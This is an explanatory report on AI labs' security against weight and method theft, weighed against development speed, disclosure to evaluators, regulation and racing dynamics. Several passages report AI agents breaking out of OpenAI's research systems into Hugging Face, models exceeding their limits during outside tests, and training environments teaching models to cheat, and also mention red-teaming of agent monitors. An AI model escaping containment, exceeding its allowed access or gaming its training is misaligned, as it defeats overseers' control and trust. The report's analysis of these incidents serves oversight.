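The Soviet atomic bomb is the standard example of a theft that changed a strategic race. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The bomb closely followed the American plutonium design, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence from Los Alamos. In 1951 the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs and other spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the saving at one to two years, which would mean that espionage cut the time between Hiroshima and the first Soviet test by between a fifth and a third.

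The spies could not save more time because the design was only part of the work. The Soviet Union was short of uranium, and it had to build mines, reactors and chemical plants whatever it knew about American bombs. Soviet physicists could also design a bomb themselves, and in 1951 they tested one that was lighter than the stolen design and about twice as powerful. Uranium played much the same part then as chips do now, because a stolen design could not replace it.

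Much of the most useful information about the atomic bomb was public. The destruction of Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked. A few days later, the American government published the Smyth Report, which explained in general terms how the Manhattan Project had produced its materials. AI products now likewise show rivals that an approach works.

Stealing AI model weights differs from Soviet atomic espionage in how long the stolen material stays useful, what a spy can copy, and what the thief could use instead. A bomb design from 1945 remained useful for many years. A two-year-old AI model is obsolete, but a lead of one or two years is worth much more when the leading models improve every few months. Fuchs could pass on only knowledge, because no spy could have copied a finished bomb, whereas someone who steals weights gets the finished product. The Soviet Union also had a worse alternative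 to theft than any AI developer has today, because developers can use free models that are slightly weaker than the best ones, and there was no equivalent for the bomb.

### East Germany's stolen technology

In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson measured the effect of espionage on a whole economy rather than on a single project like the bomb. They used a database in which East Germany's foreign intelligence service had recorded the material its informants sent home. It contains almost 190,000 pieces of information, which they matched to industries by keyword. They then tested whether, from 1970 to 1989, East German productivity caught up with West Germany's faster in the industries that received more stolen information relative to their size.

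East Germany finished the Cold War far behind West Germany, but in a 2017 version of their study, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the average productivity gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without East Germany's spying. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality items, and it was greatest in industries that were already close to the West German level.

They also found evidence that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research and development. If a ministry can get a Western design from its spies, it has less reason to pay engineers to invent one, and the country then depends on stealing the next design too. This can leave it behind its competitors. In 1988, for example, East Germany presented a one-megabit memory chip developed with the help of smuggled Western technology, years after foreign companies had started selling such chips. It never managed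 to produce the chip in large numbers.

These figures do not carry over directly to AI. Planners set East German prices, which makes the country's productivity hard to measure, and factory managers faced little competition, so they had little reason to use what the spies brought. A Western embargo also kept them from buying much of the equipment the stolen designs required. Chinese AI developers face a partial embargo on chips, but they compete hard and employ many of the field's best researchers. They are also close to the leaders, which is where Glitz and Meyersson found the largest gains, so the East German average probably understates what a good stolen method would do for them.

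The effect on the thief's own research may also occur in AI. CNAS notes that China's industry for producing expert training data and practice tasks for models is less developed than that of the United States, and suggests that distillation may have substituted for it. If so, American companies would set Chinese developers back at first by blocking distillation, but would also give them a strong reason to build that industry at home. After a few years, Chinese developers might depend on American models much less than they do now.

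## What security costs in development speed

Security lengthens a laboratory's lead only if it sets the laboratory back less than theft would advance its rivals.

### How protection slows research

| What slows research | Example | Falls mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for approval | Someone must test and sign every program that reads the weights; two people must open the most sensitive research | Both |
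| Ideas that do not meet | Researchers cannot discuss their work with other compartments | Insight security |
| Forbidden tools | No AI coding assistants that run on outside servers | Insight security |
| Computing time lost to checks | Chips encrypt the data they exchange during training | Weight security |
| Engineers moved from other work | Product teams rebuild access controls | Both |
| Candidates who decline to join | Travel limits, searches and no remote work | Insight security |

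Waiting for permission slows short experiments proportionally more than long ones. A half-day wait adds 10 per cent to the time a five-day experiment takes, and 50 per cent to a one-day experiment. The real loss is smaller because the researcher can do something else while waiting. But an AI agent that finishes an experiment in an hour would lose most of its speed if a person had to approve each one.

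ISL4 in RAND's scale for insights bans outside coding assistants. The ban would hurt a frontier developer less than most companies, because the developer can run its own model inside the secure network. ISL4 also requires employees to take holidays and rotate jobs, which gives a substitute the chance to notice something odd but leaves the work to someone who knows it less well.

Lost computing time probably matters less than it seems. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, confidential computing made training on one eight-chip server take 10 to 13 per cent longer. At the top of that range, a developer would get about 11 per cent less computing from the same chips. But RAND's figures imply that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, so the developer would reach each level of effective compute only about 16 days late. That delay would not grow unless the shortage of computing also held back the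 experiments that lead to better methods. By contrast, a rule that made every researcher 11 per cent slower would delay the developer by about 40 days in the first year and another 40 in the next.

According to a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, both to attract staff and because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. With strict security, they would attract fewer staff and make fewer breakthroughs, though the candidates who stay away are hard to count.

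### Why ideas cost more to guard than weights

Most employees never need to read the weights, so they would hardly notice the measures that protect the weights, but rules that protect ideas affect nearly everyone's working day.

Suppose a laboratory divides 200 researchers into ten equal compartments. Of the 19,900 possible pairs of researchers, only 1,900 would share a compartment, so about 90 per cent of pairs could no longer talk freely. The loss of useful conversation would be much smaller, since people on the same team have the most to discuss. But in some of the lost conversations, researchers would have combined two ideas that nobody in either compartment could have combined alone.

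Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security at the two highest levels to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights. At ISL5, staff would have to follow the rules even during outages or serious operational problems. They suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

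The experts RAND consulted argued hard about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption these measures would cause. But few on either side denied that strong security was needed or that it was disruptive.

Weight security can also slow development substantially at the top level, SL5. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues might rule out training one model at several sites. If it did, a developer that needed several sites for its largest run would lose far more than a few per cent of its development speed.

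Estimates of the total slowdown are rare and rough. Aschenbrenner uses a round figure of 10 per cent in an argument and did not derive it from measurements. Thiergart expects the usual government measures to burden the industry more than it can bear. In a proposal published by the think tank IFP, Nevo accepts that moving fast conflicts with keeping systems secure.

### Engineers moved to security in 2026

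In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

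Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Both changes help defend against theft, and the company says it made them partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It was also worried about the growing number of AI agents working inside the company.

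The effort did not stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 in June and Opus 5 in July. These releases are only weak evidence that it slowed development only a little. Much of the work on those models may have been done before April, and nobody outside the company knows how good they would have been, or when they would have come out, without the interruption.

In August, OpenAI moved some of its engineers to security work. Reuters, citing a single source, put the share at a quarter of the company's "production" engineers, while the Czech portal Volný (2026) reports that a quarter of OpenAI's "product" engineers took part in a security sprint. Production engineers usually keep live services running and product engineers build new features, so the two versions imply somewhat different effects on development speed. Neither group mainly trains models, but OpenAI says that its sprint, probably part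 of the same effort, also drew on research staff and took priority over everything except critical business operations.

Neither account says how long the engineers worked on security. If it was three months, OpenAI would have lost about 6 per cent of a year's work from that group, and the effect on research would presumably have been smaller.

OpenAI tightened its security largely in response to the actions of its own AI agents. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) links the stricter requirements to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of its research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's effort began before it discovered its own similar incidents. Both companies were therefore working on several dangers at once, and the number of engineers they moved overstates how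 much work went into keeping out spies.

Other delays at Anthropic had little to do with espionage. In April it froze changes to the environments where it trains models by trial and error for about a month, because some of those environments were teaching models to cheat. After the July incidents, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks. Counting these delays as time spent protecting weights would greatly overstate how much security slows development.

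Moving engineers to security work also slows development mostly temporarily, whereas a rule about approvals takes time every day. AI may reduce the temporary slowdown. Help Net Security reports that AI systems now sort almost all of OpenAI's initial security alerts before a person sees them. OpenAI's president, Brockman, said one of the company's tools found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes and dealt with them in another hour. A personal website is much simpler than a laboratory, but similar tools may mean that the same repairs need fewer engineers in a few years.

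### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress gave the Patent Office the power to keep an invention secret if disclosure might harm public safety or defence. The office withheld the patent for as long as the secrecy order lasted, and the inventor could not appeal. Gross (2022) studied what happened to inventions and companies under these orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. The office issued more than 11,000 orders during the war, covering about one in 25 applications. In computing and communications, a category that included radar, nearly one in three or four patents was under an order at some point between 1942 and 1944.

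Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, which would have skewed a simple comparison of secret and public patents. Gross therefore relied on differences in how long secrecy lasted. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once on 30 November 1945, so inventions from 1940 had usually been secret for years, and those from 1945 only for months. For each filing year, Gross compared secret patents with others in the same technical class. Secrecy delayed patents from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average, and those from 1945 hardly at all.

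He then counted how often later patents cited each invention, to measure how much other inventors had built on it. The effect was clearest among companies without government research contracts. Relative to comparable public patents, their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a citation than those from 1940. He also estimated that the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations. The difference appeared mainly in citations from inventions made three or four years later and then faded, which suggests that secrecy delayed or prevented one generation of follow-on work but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

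Gross found no such effect for companies that did research for the government. These companies could ask permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, which may have let the people best placed to use it continue their work. If so, a laboratory could reduce how much secrecy slows its development by making it easy for the right people to get access.

Companies with a large share of their patent applications under secrecy orders were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies without a government customer. Some companies may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead of patents, but Gross thinks that explanation would fit large companies better than small ones.

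Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont for new chemical terms from wartime patents. The catalogues included about one in ten of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed for secrecy, but almost none of the terms from secret patents in 1944 or 1946.

The patent secrecy programme seems to have achieved its purpose. Before 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents appeared in books and public patents no more often than other new words did. Their use jumped as soon as the secrecy orders ended.

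For AI, the study applies best to secrecy between companies. Leading laboratories have already stopped publishing many of their advances, so much of this slowdown is already happening, and tighter security would add less to it. The wartime orders also withheld patent rights and often blocked sales, whereas an AI laboratory can profit from a training method while keeping it secret. The laboratory should therefore have more reason to keep investing than many of the companies Gross studied.

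### Talking across compartments at Los Alamos

Most Manhattan Project workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss it only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, worked differently. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded General Leslie Groves to let scientists talk fairly freely inside the laboratory in exchange for tight control over what left it.

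By June 1943, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, anyone at Los Alamos could read documents that would help their work. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, though it urged people to think before they spoke. It also started a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly. Groves complained that the meetings covered too much of the wider project, and Oppenheimer replied that they raised morale. The two men agreed to admit scientists but exclude technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, although Los Alamos needed this information.

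Outside the laboratory the rules were severe, though even in wartime the need to attract good scientists limited how strict they could be. At first, residents could leave the area only in emergencies, and from December 1943 censors read their private letters. Groves had also wanted to put the scientists in uniform, but he gave way when many of the people Oppenheimer was trying to recruit objected.

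Los Alamos designed and built its weapons in less than three years, so this much openness did not prevent very fast work. We cannot tell how much time the openness saved, because no second laboratory attempted the same task with strict compartments. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, also warns that the scientists' contribution was only one of many parts the project depended on. The factories that produced uranium and plutonium could work in compartments, and they determined much of the timetable.

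In *Los Alamos from Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young technicians had spent nine months solving three problems on calculating machines without knowing what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine problems in three months, about nine times the earlier pace. Feynman told the story some thirty years later, and the explanation may not account for the whole speedup, because the group had also found better ways to run its machines. Some of those improvements, though, came from the technicians themselves once they understood the work.

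The openness at Los Alamos also exposed secrets to Soviet spies. Fuchs and Theodore Hall, both scientists there, passed on bomb designs. Compartments might have reduced what each could learn, but they would probably have helped less against Fuchs, whose own work covered much of what he gave away. An AI laboratory that copied Oppenheimer's arrangement would find its perimeter harder to secure, because its researchers live in ordinary cities and can take jobs with competitors.

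### When security preserves a lead

How much slowdown a leader should accept depends on how much of its lead a theft would destroy. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader is 9 months ahead, that a theft would cut this to 2 months, and that security slows the leader throughout a period of 24 months. The follower's own pace stays the same. The expected lead at the end, in months, is:

9 − (chance of theft × 7) − (slowdown × 24)

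If theft is certain without security and security always prevents it, security saves 7 months of lead. It is worth having as long as it slows development by less than 7/24, or about 29 per cent.

In practice, security only makes theft less likely. If it cuts the chance from 60 to 20 per cent, it saves 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 months on average, and the limit on the slowdown falls to 2.8/24, or about 12 per cent.

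| Slowdown from security | Lead if security prevents an otherwise certain theft | Average lead if security cuts the chance of theft from 60% to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No security | 2.0 months | 4.8 months |
| 5% | 7.8 months | 6.4 months |
| 10% | 6.6 months | 5.2 months |
| 15% | 5.4 months | 4.0 months |
| 25% | 3.0 months | 1.6 months |

With Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 per cent, the less effective kind of security adds only 0.4 months, or about 12 days, to the average lead. Someone who thinks a very short lead is especially dangerous might still accept that security, because it makes a successful theft much less likely.

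The same numbers give a rough test for a single measure. If a measure slows the leader by 1 per cent, it sets the leader back 0.24 months over the period, so it has to lower the chance of theft by at least 3.4 percentage points. A limit on data leaving the weight store could pass easily if it hardly slows researchers, while splitting up research teams could fail if departing employees still carried the same ideas to rivals.

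The limit depends heavily on the assumption that the follower keeps the full benefit of the theft until the end. If stolen weights went out of date and the follower kept only 2 of the 7 months, the limit would fall from 12 to about 3 per cent. Stolen methods stay useful for longer, so keeping them secret justifies a larger slowdown, but protecting them also slows development the most.

The other assumption is that the slowdown lasts two years. If a theft would matter only in one particular six-month period, and the leader accepted strict security only for those months, the limit would rise to about 47 per cent. This supports the plan to prepare SL5 in advance and switch it on late.

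### If slower development is a benefit

These calculations count every month of delay as a loss. People who think AI is advancing too fast for anyone to make it safe may see the delay as an advantage. Anthropic writes that the world would benefit if the industry adopted, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace. In another proposal, IFP argues that deliberately pacing automated AI research need not slow innovation overall. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, and society could gain a great deal by using the systems it already has more widely.

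However, security is a clumsy way to get that delay. It slows only the developers who adopt it, so a careless competitor gains on them, whereas a coordinated pace would apply to both. It also slows work that people worried about safety want to speed up. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need access to its weights, and under the SL5 draft they would have to get their programs tested and signed like everyone else.

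## What secrecy hides from outsiders

A laboratory can protect its weights and still disclose what its models can do. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release but publicly described the model's hacking abilities. Security requires a company to hide its weights and many of its methods, but outsiders mostly want to know how capable the models are, what risks the company has found and what has gone wrong. A company could publish most of that without helping a thief. Some facts about risk reveal methods, however, and anyone who checks the published facts needs inside access.

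### Where facts about risk reveal methods

A report on the capabilities of a product already on sale gives rivals little new information, since they can try the product themselves, as they did with OpenAI's o1. A report on an unreleased model could give them useful hints months before they could try it.

Safety claims are harder to check without revealing a lab's methods. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims about OpenAI's models that are being examined by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers. To check that tests cannot provoke a model into undermining its safeguards, Apollo mainly needs the model. To check that no model has tried this during OpenAI's own work, it needs records of that work. To check that training gave the models no incentive to try, it needs training data and details of how OpenAI rewards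 its models, which are among the methods a competitor would most want. Checking the fourth claim, that a model's reasoning would reveal any attempt, may require the hidden reasoning that OpenAI accuses people linked to Moonshot of trying to extract.

Facts about weak defences can also help an attacker. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. It later did the same at OpenAI with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. METR reports that both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. A company has good reason to withhold details of such flaws until it has fixed them, but not to hide that they existed.

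### The outside tester as a security risk

Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal systems. By the estimate from Dean's workshop, adding six people to a group of 200 would raise the chance that it includes a spy or coerced person from 51 to about 52 per cent, so their access would add little to that risk.

The evaluator's own computers may be a bigger risk. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR access key and used it to run AI models for three weeks, using up about $600,000 in credits, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But at the price of output from Anthropic's Fable, $600,000 buys 12 billion tokens, nearly twice as many as Epoch estimates were in the worked examples behind DeepSeek's R1. A stolen key to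 an unreleased model with readable reasoning could therefore be very useful for distillation.

Evaluators can reduce this risk. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only small groups of its staff may see the most sensitive. METR's researchers at Anthropic use the company's hardware and offices. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol by sending requests to OpenAI's servers, so it didn't need a copy of the weights.

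An outside tester needs to contain the model as well as protect the developer's secrets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had acted beyond the intended limits during tests at two outside partners.

### How protection turns into silence

Limiting knowledge of a training method to cleared employees keeps it from spies, but also from colleagues who might notice that it makes a model less safe. When OpenAI restricted discussion of o1 in this way, everyone else lost the chance to object before release.

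When a lab reviews outside research before publication, it can also remove material that would hurt its reputation, not just secrets. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post. Communications staff are there partly to protect the company's reputation, so their review may cover more than trade secrets. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could at least take it into account.

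The most important information hidden from outsiders may concern models that companies use only internally. Developers usually publish test results when they release a model, so a company that keeps its best model for its own research lacks the usual occasion to publish them. OpenAI's current arrangement with Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, bars Transluce from publishing results about such models.

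Companies can give outsiders more access than this without giving up their secrets. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

### Disclosure is low and probably falling

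The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly survey led by researchers at Stanford, scores AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, the latest edition. Stanford HAI reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but warns that the criteria changed. The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the drop in the average overstates how much a typical company changed.

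The 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index fell into three groups, with average scores of around 75, 35 and 15 (Stanford University, 2025). Because the differences are so large, secrecy seems to be partly a choice. Companies also disclose more when asked. For the 2024 edition, the researchers invited each company to prepare a report, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16 indicators each (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months*, 2024).

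*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use the finished models and with what effects. Fear of theft could explain some of the secrecy about data and computing power, since both reveal something about methods. It does not explain the secrecy about use and effects well, because that information would hardly help anyone build a model.

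In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may insist on this information. But the highest scorer, IBM, does not compete at the frontier and has less to lose from a leak, so its openness doesn't prove that OpenAI could safely disclose as much.

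### Is security a pretext?

Critics suspect that companies use security as an excuse to protect their commercial interests. In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Reuters also saw a contract that prevents an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

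Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that returning evaluators control their methods, conclusions and publications, while new ones need its approval at first. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It removes confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major cuts.

Fear of competitors is a legitimate reason to keep a method secret, and it often coincides with fear of spies. A published training recipe would reach Google and a Chinese laboratory on the same day. Fear of spies does not explain hiding facts that are embarrassing but useless to a thief, such as how many times a company's agents escaped their controls or whether it broke a promise about safety. Outsiders can reasonably be suspicious of a company that cites security to hide such facts.

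Someone who has read both the full and public versions of a document can check what the public one omits. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research, it saw five passages that were left out of the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions (METR). For an earlier pilot, it interviewed key employees. METR tries to say where its conclusions rest on evidence the public cannot see.

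METR and Redwood made a similar check after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, their edits had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

These cases offer little support for the claim that companies black out bad news by calling it a trade secret. They are weaker evidence about information that evaluators never see, and too little time to review material can hide as much from evaluators as redaction does. METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"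 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

### What the law requires

European and American laws ask developers both to protect their models and to disclose risks. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and to report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026), but Article 55 remains in force.

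A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. A company that signs it must defend against insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any other attackers it should expect. It must report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days. It also sends the office its safety framework, so officials can learn more than the public.

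Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define the term. They propose a common way to describe levels of access, because evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on public disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, including how they protect unreleased weights and manage risks from models used internally. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted text for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, which makes it riskier to give a false reason for a redaction. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million,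 although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation.

Under SB 53, developers must report a theft of weights to California only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would not have to tell the state, though a signatory of the European code would have to tell the AI Office.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois measure, SB 315, provides for audits. An audit could test whether a company follows its published framework, which outsiders cannot tell from the document alone.

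The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks remained voluntary. No law yet entitles an outside evaluator to work inside a frontier laboratory.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The first agreements differ a great deal.

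| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to model architecture, customer data or legally privileged information | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
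| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with selected models and tests of their behaviour | Nothing about models used only internally |

Anthropic's agreement with METR, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, comes closer to the pledge. METR can compare what Anthropic tells the public with much of what the company knows, and Anthropic encourages its staff to speak to METR as they would to colleagues. The arrangement has only just begun, so nobody knows how either side will behave when METR finds something damaging.

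Apollo Research's evaluators at OpenAI have no access to the company's Slack. If an employee outside the approved group approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

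OpenAI says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to work more closely with them. It has also engaged METR to examine its largest training run by trial and error, and a fourth group, Goodfire, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi welcomes these projects but says they fall well short of Altman's promise, because none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The projects also don't test whether OpenAI could stop a thief.

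The evaluators' independence is also in question, because the companies choose them. Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter setting out minimum conditions for such work, including that evaluators control their own findings and are protected from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide, evaluators also argued that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the laboratory.

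Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks (UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*). But bank inspectors have more power to demand information than METR does, because they have a legal right to be there and the bank cannot choose them. They also keep most of what they find confidential, while METR has more freedom to tell the public.

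### Whistleblowers

An employee who already has access can reveal what a company left out of its reports, so RAND lists protected whistleblowing among its security measures. A good reporting channel also helps security, because staff who see a weakness can report it instead of ignoring it or taking documents to a journalist.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and worry that someone will search their personal phones. If he is right, the dismissals could limit what evaluators learn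 even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks when they report a danger to California's attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to an evaluator. Companies that want embedded evaluators to hear about problems will have to say clearly what staff may tell evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do.

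### Telling the government in confidence

Governments can also examine a model without publishing what they learn. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given the American and British AI institutes early versions of its o3 model to test for dangerous capabilities. Large developers regularly send California summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, and the state can keep these summaries out of public records. Officials can act on this information, but the public has to trust that they understood it and would act if necessary.

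Auditors with security clearances could inspect the architecture that METR may not see, test the limits on outgoing data and publish only a verdict. Anthropic's security auditors already do a small part of this, but they work to general standards. Nobody seems to have tried the full version at a frontier laboratory. It would be especially suitable for checking whether the weights are safe, because publishing a detailed answer would help a thief.

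Court cases may reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest the allegation, but a court can order the company to hand over documents, which none of its invited evaluators can do.

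## Theft risk and racing between rivals

Secrecy hides a lab's progress from rivals as well as the public, and good security also stops rivals from copying its work. Both could change how hard the leading projects race and what risks they take. Aschenbrenner hopes that a secure leader would take more care, while Kokotajlo expects a race whether or not the leader is secure. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of such races. Few models include theft, but they show how rivals might behave when a lead shrinks or when they find out how close they are.

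### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and an upper limit. Each team then chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster that ruins everyone, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

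A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and both know that the leader's capability is 1.6 and the follower's is 1.0. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, its score is 0.8, and the follower can win with a safety just below 0.2. The follower's AI would then probably cause a disaster, but the follower prefers a chance of nearly one in five to certain defeat. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, its score is 1.0. The follower could match that only by taking no precautions at all, which would mean certain disaster, and it likes that no better than losing. So the leader can afford a safety of 0.6, which is exactly its lead, and the chance of disaster is 40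 per cent. In general:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

If the follower now steals enough to raise its capability to 1.4, the lead and the leader's safety both fall to 0.2, and the chance of disaster doubles to 80 per cent. At an enmity of 0.5, the same theft would cut the leader's safety from 1 to 0.4 and raise the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent. The race would still be safer than at an enmity of 1, but the theft would raise the risk by more, because the lead had been large enough for complete safety.

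A theft that the leader knows about can hurt the thief. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower values a safe victory by its rival at 0.5. If theft narrows the lead from 0.4 to 0.1, the follower still loses, but the winner's safety drops from 0.8 to 0.2, so the follower's expected payoff falls from 0.4 to 0.1. In this model, the thief gains only if it gets well ahead or the leader does not notice the theft.

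### When rivals know how close they are

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when the teams know less. With two teams, the safety that the winner chooses depends on what it knows:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses the upper limit on capability divided by twice the enmity.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses that capability divided by 1 plus the enmity.
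- If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses its lead divided by the enmity.

Safety can never exceed 1, so a higher limit on capability makes skill matter more in the race and cutting corners matter less. The chance of disaster is an average over all the capabilities the teams might have.

| Limit on capability | Enmity | Disaster if nobody knows anything | Disaster if each team knows only its own capability | Disaster if both know both |
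|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A race is safest when teams know nothing about where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would help. This is also the least realistic condition for laboratories that constantly test their own models.

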